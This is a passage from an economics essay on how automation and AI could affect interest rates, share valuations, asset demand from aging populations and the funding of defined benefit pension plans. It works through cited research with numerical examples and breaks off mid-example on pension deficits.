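American shareholders have already gained from a shift of income toward profits. *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations* (Gormsen and Lazarus, 2025) cites an estimate that unexpected increases in profits' share of income produced about 40 percent of the return on US shares since 1989.

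### When interest rates move share prices

Gormsen and Lazarus argue that the effect of lower interest rates on share prices depends on why rates fall. If people become more willing to save, perhaps because the population is aging, the required return on shares falls by as much as the interest rate, and share prices rise. If rates fall because investors expect slower growth, they also expect smaller dividends. If rates fall because the future looks riskier, the equity premium rises and offsets some or all of the fall in rates.

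Gormsen and Lazarus used professional forecasts and option prices to separate three causes of falling long-run interest rates in the G7 countries from 1990 to 2023. The overall fall in a country's rate was unrelated to the change in its share valuations, but the part caused by greater willingness to save explained about 80 percent of the differences between countries in how valuations changed. Seven countries make a small sample, but year-to-year US share returns show a similar pattern. They estimate that a one-percentage-point fall in rates from this cause raises US share prices by about 20 percent, and that greater willingness to save accounts for only about 35 percent of the decline in US rates since 1990.

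If fear of losing wages pushed the safe rate down, share prices wouldn't necessarily rise. In Maresca's second paper, the equity premium rises so much that investors require a return of more than 20 percent on shares. If dividends grew by 11 percent a year along with the economy, the price-dividend ratio would be at most about 11, compared with about 14 for a safe rate of 3 percent, a premium of 6 percent and dividend growth of 2 percent. Bondholders would gain from the fall in rates, but shareholders would have to rely on faster dividend growth.

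### Profits that nobody can buy yet

The dividends in the formula come from companies that an investor can buy today. Total profits also include those of companies that don't exist yet, and in a fast-changing economy the difference could be large.

*Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015) found that since about 1960, dividends per share of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had grown about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than total dividends. The main reason is that new companies keep joining the index. Suppose an investor owns $1 billion of shares, or 1 percent of a $100 billion market, and companies worth $2 billion join it. To own a matching slice of the new companies without putting in more money, she sells about $20 million of her old shares. Her $1 billion is now only about 0.98 percent of the market, so she receives a smaller portion of total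 dividends. Over 30 years, total dividends growing at 4 percent a year more than triple, while dividends per share growing at 2 percent rise by 81 percent.

Savers can't avoid losing profits to new companies by buying shares in them early. *Displacement Risk and Asset Returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012) starts from the fact that innovation enriches people who are not yet in the market. Someone who will found a company in 2040 may be in primary school now, and can't sell shares in it to today's 40-year-olds. When the innovation comes, these savers lose part of their profits, and perhaps part of their wages, to people they had no way of investing in. The paper calls this displacement risk.

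Displacement can worry investors even in a year when the economy grows. Suppose ten households each consume 100. The next year total consumption grows by 10 percent, but one lucky household consumes 290 and the other nine consume 90 each. If their utility has a curvature of 1, an extra dollar is worth about 3 percent more, on average across the households, than the year before. If all ten had shared the growth equally, it would be worth 9 percent less. Investors therefore dislike assets that lose value in such years, as shares of existing companies do.

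The 2015 paper estimates how much this dislike adds to the equity premium. Between 1966 and 2012, a hypothetical index with no exposure to displacement would have had a premium about two percentage points, or roughly a third, lower. The estimates are not very precise.

Suppose automation raises the growth of total dividends from 4 to 7 percent a year, but new companies account for 5 points of that growth instead of 2. Dividends of existing companies still grow by 2 percent a year. If their shareholders' consumption grows no faster than before and they still require a 6 percent return, the price-dividend ratio stays at 25. If the required return rises to 9 percent as the wider economy grows faster, the ratio falls to 14. Total profits grow rapidly in both cases, but existing shareholders gain nothing in the first and lose in the second.

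Pension funds can buy stakes in young companies through private-equity funds, which invest in companies that are not on the stock market. *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2025) explains why this gives them only limited protection. A handful of new companies make nearly all the gains, and each private-equity fund owns only some of the candidates, so a pension fund can easily miss the ones that displace its older holdings. Consistent with this, US public pension plans' returns on private equity and similar assets from 2003 to 2018 differed much more from plan to plan than their returns on listed shares.

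### AI shares as insurance

If some of the companies that gain from automation are already publicly traded, savers can buy their shares instead. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models how this would affect share prices. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper does not represent the Board's views.

In the model, a typical household invests in the stock market. Each year there is a small chance of what Chen calls a singularity, a sudden jump in what AI can do that also displaces the household's income. The main assumptions are:

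- The singularity raises the economy's total consumption by 50 percent but halves the household's share of it, so the household's own consumption falls by 25 percent (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75).
- Listed AI companies pay 15 percent of all dividends beforehand. The singularity gives them a fifth of everyone else's part, which brings them to 32 percent.
- The curvature of utility is 4, consumption otherwise grows by 2 percent a year, and the household values next year's satisfaction at 96 percent of this year's.

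After a singularity an extra dollar is worth (1/0.75)⁴, or about 3.2 times as much to the household. AI companies' dividends also rise to 3.2 times their former level, because their part has more than doubled in an economy half as large again. Other companies' dividends rise by only a fifth. AI shares thus pay the most when the household needs money badly, and it will pay a high price for them beforehand:

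| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | Price-dividend ratio, AI shares | Price-dividend ratio, other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A 1 percent annual chance of rapid labor-replacing automation is enough to double the price of AI shares relative to other shares. The risk of human extinction narrows this gap, because AI shares act as insurance against automation, and insurance is worthless if nobody survives to claim on it.

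AI shares act like insurance against a singularity, earning less than other shares in years without one. At the 1 percent setting, AI shares return about 5.8 percent in such a year and other shares about 9.7 percent. In the year of a singularity, money in AI shares grows to about 2.5 times its value and money in other shares to about 1.3 times.

The result depends on the household being unable to buy much of the wealth that a singularity creates, because that wealth goes to founders, early investors and companies that are still private. Listed AI shares therefore cover only part of the household's loss. If the household could buy all of the wealth in advance, its consumption would grow with the economy and it would have nothing to insure against. The model's equations then give ratios of about 9.1 for AI shares and 8.8 for others. A government that credibly promised to compensate displaced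 households would also lower the price of AI shares, because those households would have less to insure against.

How much listed companies gain matters almost as much. If a singularity gave listed companies only a twentieth of other companies' part instead of a fifth, because newcomers took the rest, the ratios would be about 18 and 15. Displacement risk therefore weakens the insurance that Chen describes. The model also values the whole stock market unrealistically low, at about 15 times dividends. The S&P 500 trades at a higher multiple even of its earnings, which are larger than its dividends. If a singularity multiplied output by ten while halving the household's consumption, the equations would give no finite price. The model is more useful for comparing AI shares with other shares than for predicting the price of either.

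AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote nearly all of the paper. Chen gave them a page-and-a-half outline and a set of tests, the agents repeatedly wrote, checked and revised the text and code, and Chen then corrected a few errors by hand. His preface says that Proposition 3 is wrong as written. The proposition holds that households unable to insure themselves may rationally want to block AI even when a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, but the proof works only without extinction risk, which Chen had forgotten to exclude. The agents that tested the paper missed the mistake. The price calculations don't rely on this proposition, and solving the model's equations separately gives the same 26.5 and 13.3.

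Older evidence supports the idea that investors accept lower returns for this kind of protection. In the 2015 study of dividends, the tenth of companies whose shares held up best when newcomers displaced older firms returned about 3.5 percentage points a year less than the tenth that suffered most. Recent evidence on AI is harder to reconcile with this idea. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that companies more exposed to AI went on to earn higher returns, although shares that provide insurance should earn less. One possible explanation is that investors have been raising their estimates of what AI will do, since the shares of highly exposed companies reacted strongly when AI companies released leading models. Such revisions can produce high returns for a few years even if the expected return is low.

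*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) is a more direct test, but it has not settled the matter. It sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025 by type of risk and checked whether shares sensitive to each type earned different returns. They did for only some types. The category that includes job losses also covers inequality, resource use and environmental damage, and the paper suggests that their effects on companies may offset each other.

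Chen's household can buy shares, unlike the workers in Maresca's second paper, so its fear of losing income raises the price of AI shares instead of bonds.

### A boom that leaves data centers behind

High share prices might also reflect a mistake by investors, which could still be useful. Caballero describes an economy that can settle in one of two states, with either little AI capital or a lot. The high-capital state can sustain itself once reached, because the wealthy owners of capital then accept a low return. An economy that starts with little AI capital must cross a threshold to get there, and it would never do so if investors valued everything correctly.

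Over-optimism can carry it across. Suppose investors believe that capital earns 4 points a year more than it really does, and companies build more data centers as a result. Each year's results are disappointing, and the belief fades along the path

belief after t years = initial belief / (1 + h × t)

where h measures how fast investors learn at the start. If h is 0.25, the extra 4 points shrink to 2 after four years and to 1 after twelve. If h is 1, they shrink to 1 after only three.

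Meanwhile, the growing stock of data centers reduces the amount of optimism needed to keep the boom going, until at the threshold no optimism is needed. The outcome depends on which happens first:

| | The economy reaches the threshold first | The belief fades too early |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Settle at a level that profits justify | Crash at once |
| Data centers | Stay, and companies build more | Wear out, and companies don't replace them all |
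| Wages | End up higher, though workers' share of income is lower | Go back to where they started |
| Interest rate | Ends up lower than before the boom | Returns to its old level |

Investors bear the loss in both cases. If the interest rate during the boom is 8 percent and 4 points of that come from the mistaken belief, their capital actually returns 4 percent. They also consume less to fund the construction. Rising share prices don't prevent this, because capital owners as a group can consume only the income from their capital minus what they spend on new capital, whatever the market value of their holdings. If the boom succeeds, they eventually recover some or all of this by owning more capital in a richer economy.

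Workers in the model gain without risking anything, but Caballero assumes that they own no assets. A worker with a pension account would get the higher wage but also lose money when share prices fell, and a retiree would have the loss without the higher wage. Caballero also assumes that each unit of AI capital does a fixed amount of work, which is why wages never drop below their starting point. AI that did more work per unit could push them lower. The paper's figures are illustrations rather than estimates, so they don't show whether the present boom has gone far enough to last.

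### Land and housing

New companies can take customers from old ones, but they still need land. Gârleanu and Panageas conclude that real estate and commodities hedge displacement better than shares do, because any company can use them. Investors should therefore accept a lower return on them and pay more for each dollar of rent. If rents grow by 1 percent a year, a plot of land is worth 25 years' rent when investors require a 5 percent return and 33 years' rent when they require 4 percent.

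Homes are a less reliable hedge against automation in particular. Tenants pay rent mostly from wages, so a fall in labor income would hold down rents on ordinary apartments even if companies and wealthy buyers bid up land elsewhere.

### Where valuations stand

American shares have become cheaper this year relative to expected profits. At the end of 2025 the S&P 500 cost 22.0 times the earnings that analysts expected over the next 12 months, according to the data company FactSet. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026) reports that the ratio had fallen to 17.7 by November 5, 2026, the lowest in three years and below its ten-year average of 19.1, because share prices had risen by 7 percent during the year and earnings estimates by 34 percent.

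Other measures still look expensive. Economists at the European Central Bank judged in the bank's latest stability review that prices were historically high, especially in technology and AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *technology sector valuations raise concerns for euro area investors* (2026), published in June. Robert Shiller's ratio, which divides the price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, was near 39 in early November, more than double its long-run average. (That figure comes from The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026), a website that uses AI to help write its articles.)

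The two ratios differ so much because profits have jumped. Analysts expect next year's earnings to be about 2.2 times the average of the past decade (39 divided by 17.7). Whether shares are cheap therefore depends on whether the jump lasts. If it reflects a permanent shift of income toward capital, 17.7 is the better guide. If earnings came in a quarter below forecasts, because competition forced companies to pass their savings on to customers or new companies took the business, today's price would be 23.6 times earnings.

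A price-to-earnings ratio of 17.7 means that companies earn about 5.6 percent of their share price. The Culled Criterion compares this with the 4.86 percent yield on ten-year government bonds and finds a gap of less than one point. That makes shares look worse than they are, because company earnings tend to rise with inflation but the interest on an ordinary bond doesn't. Ten-year inflation-protected bonds are a better comparison. They yielded 2.93 percent in early December, which leaves a gap of about 2.7 points.

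Share prices may rise more slowly than expected profits because investors think part of those profits will go to companies that are not yet listed, or because they require a higher return in a faster-growing economy. They may also doubt the profit forecasts.

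## Who buys the assets that retirees sell

When retirees sell shares and bonds to cover their living costs, someone has to buy them. In the country with 300 workers, the buyers were workers saving out of their pay. If automation cut the wage bill, those workers would have less to spend on assets, and retirees might get a low price even for shares in very profitable companies.

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades, the one in Barr's argument, where a large generation retires and has to sell its assets to a smaller one. The asset meltdown hypothesis is that asset prices then fall.

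Poterba (2004), in *Impact of Population Aging on Financial Markets in Developed Countries*, explains the idea with an imaginary economy in which people work for one period and are retired in the next. Workers save a fixed share of their pay. They can save only by buying capital from retirees, because capital never wears out and nobody can produce more of it. The price of a unit of capital is the workers' total saving divided by the number of units on sale.

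Suppose workers earn 100 in total and save 20, which they use to buy the 20 units of capital that retirees own, so each unit sells for 1. If the next generation has 30 percent fewer workers on the same pay, they earn 70 and save 14, so the larger generation has to sell the units it bought at 1 for 0.7 each.

The real economy would behave like this only if retirees sold most of what they owned, younger workers were the main buyers, and the supply of assets adjusted slowly. The fall in prices would also have to surprise investors, who would otherwise have sold years earlier.

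### A forecast about house prices

Mankiw and Weil (1988), in *The Baby Boom, the Baby Bust, and the Housing Market*, found that American house prices rose in the 1970s mainly because the baby boomers reached house-buying age. They predicted that inflation-adjusted prices would fall substantially over the following two decades because the next generation was smaller. Their equation implied a drop of 47 percent from 1987 to 2007, or about 3 percent a year.

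House prices instead rose about 3.5 percent a year from 1987 to 2004, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Housing Markets and Demographics*. By 2004 a house cost about three times what the forecast implied.

The equation was unreliable from the start. *Are Real House Prices Likely to Decline by 47 Percent?* found that it fitted only the 1950s and 1960s, and that its cumulative prediction for 1970 to 1987 was off by a factor of four. The paper's own forecast, a fall of 10 to 15 percent, was also wrong about the direction. The San Francisco Fed noted that other sources of demand might have hidden a real demographic effect, but an effect so easily hidden is a poor basis for a forecast.

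### How fast retirees sell

Real retirees sell much more slowly than those in the imaginary economy. Poterba compared the financial assets of American households of different ages in 1989, 1995 and 2001. Assets rose steeply between the ages of 40 and 55 and fell little after that. But no survey can fully separate the effects of age, generation and market conditions. A 75-year-old in 2001, for example, had lived through the Depression and the Second World War, unlike a 45-year-old.

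The top 1 percent of shareholders held nearly half of all American corporate stock when Poterba wrote, and people that rich rarely need to sell shares to pay their bills.

Employers' defined benefit plans, which Poterba's survey figures leave out, have less choice about selling because they have to pay benefits as their members age. Schieber and Shoven (1994), in *The Consequences of Population Aging on Private Pension Fund Saving and Asset Markets*, projected that American private pensions would stop adding to national saving in the 2020s, and speculated about the effect on asset prices. Pension providers across the OECD still generally took in more than they paid out in 2024, but American plans may differ.

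Poterba (2001), in *Demographic Structure and Asset Returns*, concluded that the boomers' retirement would have only a small effect on asset prices. Andrew Abel disagreed in a companion paper. In his model, retirees keep many of their assets to leave to their heirs, yet the price of capital falls just as far as it would if they left no bequests. One explanation is that a retiree who keeps her shares doesn't add to the supply, but she has stopped buying, which lowers demand.

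### Share prices and the number of middle-aged people

*Demography and the Long-Run Predictability of the Stock Market* (Geanakoplos, Magill and Quinzii, 2004) argues that demography helps explain the long swings in American share prices after 1945. Prices rose until the mid-1960s, fell until the early 1980s and rose again until 2000. People mostly buy assets between the ages of 40 and 60, so prices should be high when there are many middle-aged people for each young adult. American births came in waves, with 52 million from 1925 to 1944, 79 million from 1945 to 1964 and 69 million from 1965 to 1984.

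In the simplest version of their model, the large generation is 50 percent larger than the small one, and everyone saves in an asset in fixed supply. When the large generation is in its best earning years, output is only 7 percent higher, but the price-to-earnings ratio is 130 percent higher.

Geanakoplos and colleagues find that foresight strengthens the effect of demography on asset prices, whereas Poterba had argued that investors who understood demography would weaken it by bidding prices up 20 years early. A large generation that expects to sell its assets at low prices also expects a poor return on its savings, so its members have to save more in middle age unless they are willing to accept a much poorer old age. The extra saving pushes prices up further during those years.

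In the United States, the ratio of people in their forties to people in their twenties accounts for 48 percent of the variation in the price-to-earnings ratio from 1910 to 2002, and 78 percent from 1965 to 2002. In Japan, this age ratio accounts for 70 percent of the variation in share prices from 1950 to 2001, and the market peaked at almost exactly the same time as the age ratio did. In Germany, it accounts for 1 percent.

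Poterba warns against trusting such figures, because eighty years of share prices include only one big baby boom. When he extrapolated from past prices, the predicted effects were too large for any of the models to explain. Brooks (2006), in *Demographic Change and Asset Prices*, used share and bond prices from many rich countries since the early 1900s and found little sign that prices would drop abruptly when the boomers retired.

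Geanakoplos and colleagues predicted in 2004 that the American price-to-earnings ratio would decline over the next 20 years. On Robert Shiller's measure, it rose from about 27 in 2004 to near 39 in November 2026. They had said that more buying by investors from developing countries could offset the shortage of middle-aged Americans.

Much of the predicted meltdown in asset prices disappears once the supply of capital can adjust. Poterba points out that if people could build capital and run it down freely, its price would always equal the cost of building more, and the shortage of workers would lower the return on capital instead. He says the consensus of more realistic models is that annual returns would be around half a percentage point lower for a generation like the boomers. A dollar grows to $2.10 in 30 years at 2.5 percent and to about $1.80 at 2 percent, so the boomers would end up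 with about a seventh less money.

In a 2007 paper, Dirk Krueger and Alexander Ludwig simulated several aging regions that trade capital with each other. The American return on capital fell by 0.86 percentage points between 2005 and 2080 in the simulation. It fell slightly less, by 0.78 points, if the United States was closed to foreign capital, because most other rich countries are aging faster.

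### How aging raised the demand for assets

*The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the meltdown hypothesis. American assets were worth 637 percent of GDP in 2024, about 300 percentage points more than in 1950, while the average return on them had fallen by about two percentage points, to 4.2 percent. If sellers had overwhelmed buyers, assets would have become cheap and their returns would have been high.

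They calculate that, at 1950 interest rates, households and foreigners would now want to hold additional assets worth about 390 percent of GDP, while the supply would have grown by only about 30 percent of GDP. They can trace 300 points of the extra demand to particular causes:

| Change between 1950 and 2024 | Effect on asset demand (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Older population | +144 |
| Higher income inequality | +121 |
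| Slower productivity growth | +89 |
| More foreign buying | +80 |
| Larger Social Security benefits | −71 |
| Lower labor share | −48 |
| Higher taxes | −15 |

Auclert and colleagues measure the effect of aging by keeping assets per person at each age at their 2016 US level and changing only the number of people of each age. Older people own much more than 30-year-olds and spend down their assets slowly, so total demand for assets rises as a country ages.

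A slowly growing economy can hold more wealth relative to output, even though retirees save little, because it needs little new saving to keep that ratio constant. Keeping assets at three times output requires saving 12 percent of output a year if the economy grows by 4 percent a year, while keeping them at six times output requires only 9 percent if it grows by 1.5 percent.

Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, models the rich countries as a group. In the model, wealth rises from 3.2 times GDP in 1970 to 6.2 times in 2050, and retirees' share of it doubles from 17 to 35 percent. Workers' holdings also rise, from about 2.7 to 4.0 times GDP, largely because workers expect longer retirements and slower growth. Rachel assumes that people learn about most of these changes only as they arrive. Even so, the model has no crash, and the safe interest rate falls faster than it would if people had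 foreseen everything.

Auclert and colleagues expect aging to add another 220 percent of GDP to American demand for assets by 2100. The delayed effects of past increases in inequality bring the total to about 300 percent, and this added demand alone would lower interest rates by about 1.2 percentage points. But aging also raises spending on Social Security and health care. At current tax and benefit levels, new government debt would add nearly 500 percent of GDP to the supply of assets by 2100, and interest rates would rise. They calculate that debt could reach 250 percent of GDP without raising interest rates, but only if Congress permanently raised taxes or cut spending by at least 10 percent of GDP.

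The forecast is reassuring about aging, since baby boomers have held on to their assets, but less so about automation. It assumes that the labor share stays at its current level, and in the model a lower share reduces the assets households can afford to hold. Auclert and colleagues also try a scenario in which productivity growth rises to 3 percent, possibly because of AI. Asset supply rises, asset demand falls, and interest rates go up. In Rachel's AI scenario, the safe rate rises by about one percentage point over several years.

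### When the buyers are poorer instead of fewer

In Poterba's model, cutting workers' pay by 30 percent lowers the asset price as much as cutting their number by 30 percent, so retirees again get 0.7 for each unit they sell.

The two cases differ in what happens to the missing wages. When a generation is smaller, nobody earns them. When automation cuts pay, the money usually goes to someone else. Suppose the 20 units of capital also pay their owners dividends of 50 during retirement, so that retirees have 70 to spend in total. The table compares three changes that each reduce wages to 70:

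| | Before | Fewer workers | Automation, existing companies get the profits | Automation, new companies get the profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Workers' saving | 20 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Price per unit | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Dividends to retirees | 50 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Retirees' total | 70 | 64 | 94 | 64 |

(The column for fewer workers is probably too kind, since machines with fewer people to run them would earn less.)

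If retirees own the companies that automate, they are much better off even though their share price has fallen by 30 percent, because they lose 6 on the sale and gain 30 in dividends. If the profits go to new companies instead, retirees are worse off, because they own shares only in the old ones.

Retirees who planned to sell a house would also lose, since an ordinary house doesn't entitle its owner to a share of profits and the buyer is usually a worker with a mortgage. If banks lend a fixed multiple of income, a buyer whose pay has fallen by a sixth can borrow a sixth less.

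Low asset prices raise the return for workers who buy. When existing companies keep the profits, workers pay 14 for assets that bring in 94 in retirement, nearly seven times as much, compared with 3.5 times before automation. But they have only 56 to live on while working, instead of 80.

### When each generation saves less than the last

A fall in saving does more damage if saving also pays for new machines. Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff analyze this case in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012). In their model, smart machines replace young, unskilled workers and make older, skilled workers more productive, so the older workers gain. The young earn less, so they save less and invest less in skills. When they are old, the economy has fewer machines and less skill than it would have had, which lowers the wages of the next generation.

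A rough example shows how the losses build up. Suppose workers' saving pays for all machines, wages rise with the cube root of the number of machines, and automation cuts wages by 30 percent for any given number of machines. The first generation earns 70 instead of 100 and saves 14 instead of 20. Its children therefore have 30 percent fewer machines and earn 62. The next generation earns 60, and wages settle at about 59. Sachs and Kotlikoff likewise find that the decline levels off, and that transfers between generations could leave everyone better off.

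In *Robots Are Us* (2015), Seth Benzell, Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Sachs apply the idea to software. High-tech workers write code, which lasts for years and works together with machines. At first their wages rise. As the stock of code grows, companies need less new code, and many programmers move to lower-paid service work. The young then save less, so the economy ends up with plenty of software but too few machines to run it.

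Both models depend heavily on the assumption that only workers save. In them, retirees spend everything they own, including the profits from the machines, and nobody else is rich enough to finance new machines. If the owners of capital reinvested a large part of their income, as Edhan and Hellman require for automation to continue without workers' saving, wages would fall less or recover.

Skills also matter in Bayraktar's adverse scenario, which assumes that automation makes it harder for low-skilled workers to move into skilled jobs. The capital stock then shrinks, even though households at every level of wealth can save. If AI instead helps these workers do so, capital increases substantially.

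### What workers expect to save

Survey evidence suggests that workers who fear for their jobs expect to save less, whereas the frightened savers in Maresca's model save more before their pay falls, which could add buyers to the market for a while. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations about Saving* (2026) uses a survey of about 1,300 American household heads and covers those who had jobs. In December 2024, 11 percent of these workers expected to save a smaller share of their earnings over the next year. A year later, 21 percent did. Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect this than similar workers who didn't.

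The combination of that fear and age made a large difference. Worried workers over 45 were 21 points more likely to expect lower saving than unworried younger workers, and this is the age at which Americans usually build up most of their financial assets. (Some of the groups in the survey were small.)

Fear of AI explains little of the overall increase so far. Only about 10 percent of workers feared losing their own job to AI in 2025, so the 8-point difference between them and other workers raises the total by less than one point. The cost of living mattered more. Among workers who could no longer afford what they had bought a year earlier, 35 percent expected to save less, compared with 11 percent of other workers.

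The survey also treated saving and investing as separate, so a worker who planned to put money into shares instead of a bank account could count as saving less. It recorded plans but not amounts. For both reasons it is weak evidence about how many shares workers will buy, but it does not support the idea that fear of automation will produce extra buyers.

### Who else could buy

In the example, 30 of income moved from wages to profits, and workers bought 6 less. If the people who received the extra 30 saved a fifth of it, as workers had done, they would buy the missing 6 and the price would stay at 1. If they saved half, buyers would have 29 to spend on 20 units, and the price would rise to 1.45. When total income doesn't change, the price falls only if the people who gain the income save a smaller share of it than the workers did.

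Rich people usually save a larger share of their income. Auclert and colleagues estimate that Americans with 10 percent more long-run income hold about 16 percent more assets. By their estimates, rising inequality has added much more to asset demand since 1950 than the falling labor share has taken away. Their measure of inequality doesn't isolate a shift from wages to profits, but wealthy buyers appear to have more than made up for workers' lost demand so far.

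Companies can also use their profits to buy back their own shares. If they spent 6 of the extra 30 this way, the price would stay at 1. Retirees as a group would gain nothing, because dividends would be 6 lower and retirees' total would still be 94. Share prices are therefore a poor measure of how automation affects retirees' income.

Foreigners have bought many U.S. assets, but much of that money came from other rich countries. Rachel estimates that the rest of the world's net holdings in rich countries as a group rose by about 15 percent of those countries' combined GDP, compared with 80 percent for the United States alone. If automation cut wages in all rich countries at once, their workers would have less to invest, and retirees would depend on owners of capital, or on savers in countries that automated more slowly, to buy their assets.

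The extra money to buy retirees' shares has to come from people who spend less than they earn. An investor who sells bonds to buy the shares doesn't provide it, because someone else then has to buy the bonds.

Retirees would run short of buyers if total wages fell and the people who gained the income spent most of it. They could also run short if those people saved a lot but put the money into new companies and data centers instead of retirees' assets. A lower labor share alone is not enough to cause a shortage. In the extreme 2030 scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labor share drops to 45 percent but total wages are about the same as without AI, so workers could buy roughly as much as they would without AI. They might still buy somewhat less, because pay shifts from office workers to people in other jobs. Each $1,000 of pay that moves from someone who saves 15 percent to someone who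 saves 10 percent reduces purchases by $50.

### How much a shortage could cost

Estimates by Auclert and colleagues give a rough idea of how far demand for assets could fall if wealthy buyers don't step in. In their model nobody inherits anything, so the assets that households want to hold are proportional to their pay. American households hold assets worth roughly 550 percent of GDP. If the labor share fell from 60 to 45 percent, they would want to hold a quarter less, a drop of about 140 percent of GDP.

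The return on assets would then rise until people were willing to hold what was on offer. For the coming decades, Auclert and colleagues estimate that one extra point of return raises the demand for assets by about 10 percent and lowers the supply by about 20 percent. The change in the return is therefore

change in return ≈ (log change in supply − log change in demand) / 30

The fall in household demand lowers total demand by 24 log points, which raises the return by about 0.8 points. Automation would also increase the supply of assets, because higher profits make companies worth more and justify more machines. If capital's share of income rose from 40 to 55 percent and all assets except government debt grew in proportion, the supply would rise by about 200 percent of GDP and the return would rise by about 1.7 points in total. That is more than the 1.2 points by which aging and past inequality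 are likely to lower the return by 2100, and automation could happen much sooner.

The 1.7-point estimate is probably too high, because the formula is meant for small changes and because leaving out inheritance exaggerates how much asset demand depends on wages. A smaller effect would still matter a great deal to anyone selling shares.

A share that pays a dividend of $4, growing by 2 percent a year, sells for $100 when investors require a 6 percent return. If the dividend rises to $5.50, in line with capital's share of income, the share would be worth $137.50 at the same required return. If a lack of buyers pushes the required return up to 7.7 percent, it would be worth about $96. A retiree who has to sell would then lose the whole gain, while one who can afford to keep the share would collect $5.50 a year instead of $4.

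## How funded pensions would fare

A defined benefit fund runs short when its assets are worth less than the cost of the pensions it has promised, and automation could change both.

### What a promise costs today

Suppose a fund has promised to pay $160 million in 12 years. If safe bonds earn 4 percent a year, the fund needs $100 million today, because that sum grows to $160 million by then (100 × 1.04¹²). The $100 million is its liability, and the 4 percent is the discount rate. At 6 percent the fund would need only $80 million, and at 2 percent it would need $126 million.

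Pension funds owe payments in many different years. Duration is the average wait for those payments, weighted by what each is worth today. With a duration of 12, a rise of one percentage point in the discount rate cuts the liability by roughly 12 percent. If pensions rise with prices, the liability depends only on inflation-adjusted rates, so a rise in bond yields that only reflects higher inflation doesn't reduce it.

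Now suppose the fund owns $80 million of assets: $50 million in shares and $30 million in bonds with a duration of 6. Its funded ratio, assets divided by liabilities, is 80 percent. The table shows the ratio after a sudden change in rates, share prices or both:

| | Shares fall 30% | Shares unchanged | Shares rise 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rates fall 2 points** | 54% | 66% | 78% |
| **Rates unchanged** | 65% | 80% | 95% |
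| **Rates rise 2 points** | 78% | 96% | 115% |

An AI boom that raised both interest rates and share prices would leave this fund with a surplus. If worried savers pushed safe rates down instead, as in Maresca's second paper, the same rise in share prices would leave the fund slightly worse off than before the boom.

British company pension funds discount their promises at bond yields, so higher interest rates have helped them a great deal. More than 80 percent of the FTSE 100 companies with a British defined benefit plan reported a surplus in their 2025 accounts, according to the pension consultancy LCP's *Pensions Bulletin 2026/21* (2026).

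American state and local plans mostly discount promised benefits at the return they expect on their investments, around 7 percent. At that rate, the promise of $160 million is valued at $71 million today, and a fund with $80 million would report a surplus. Changes in bond yields therefore hardly affect the funded ratios these plans publish. Even by this generous measure, they were $1.13 trillion short in July, which *Public pensions still $1.13T short despite best funded status since 2009* (Randall, 2026) describes as their strongest position in nearly two decades.

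### Britain's pension crisis of 2022

A fund can protect itself against changes in interest rates by buying bonds with the same duration as its promises. If the example fund put all $80 million into such bonds, its funded ratio would stay at 80 percent whether rates rose or fell, but it would need new contributions to close its deficit.

Many British pension funds in deficit wanted long-term bonds to match their promises and shares to earn more, so they borrowed to hold both. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) gives the example of a pension fund with £100. It puts £30 into a separate investment fund, which borrows £120 and buys £150 of British government bonds, known as gilts. The industry calls this liability-driven investment (LDI). The pension fund has £70 left to invest elsewhere. If gilt prices fall by 20 percent, the gilts are worth £120, and the investment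 fund owes all of that to its lenders.

In September 2022 the UK government announced tax cuts, and the yield on 30-year gilts rose by 1.3 percentage points in a few days. Lenders demanded more cash from the borrowing funds. Those funds had typically given their smaller investors a week or two to supply extra money, which was far too long to meet the demands, so the funds sold gilts. The sales lowered prices, which forced more sales. The Bank of England stopped this by buying £19.3 billion of gilts over 13 days, as its official Sarah Breeden explained in *Risks from leverage* (Breeden 2022).

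Pinter and colleagues compared gilts that the borrowing funds held in large amounts with gilts of similar maturity that they held in small amounts. Forced selling lowered the prices of the heavily held gilts by about 7 percent at the worst point, which the researchers estimate was about half of the total fall.

The pension funds had plenty of assets, and the borrowing was at most 15 to 20 percent of the combined assets of the pension funds and their investment funds. But trustees needed time to approve transfers, and investment funds with many clients had to collect cash from all of them. Higher rates even helped the pension funds by lowering the present value of the pensions they owed. In the table above, a fund's funding ratio could be rising from 80 to 96 percent while the fund still had to sell bonds at very low prices.

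Automation that pushed rates up over ten years would cause no such trouble. The danger is that investors suddenly change their minds about how fast the economy will grow. A two-point rise within a few days would be 50% larger than Britain's. Breeden reported in November 2022 that the borrowing funds had raised more than £40 billion and could withstand much larger moves than before, so a repeat in Britain would need a bigger shock.

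### Fewer members and a different sponsor

A government that uses AI for office work will eventually hire fewer people, so fewer members will pay into its pension plan, as Anthony Randazzo argues in *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions* (Randazzo). He runs the Equable Institute, which studies public pensions.

Employers usually pay off a pension deficit with a fixed percentage of payroll, and they assume that payroll will grow. Suppose the members of the example fund earn $25 million a year and their employer wants to clear the $20 million deficit in 20 years, at 4 percent interest:

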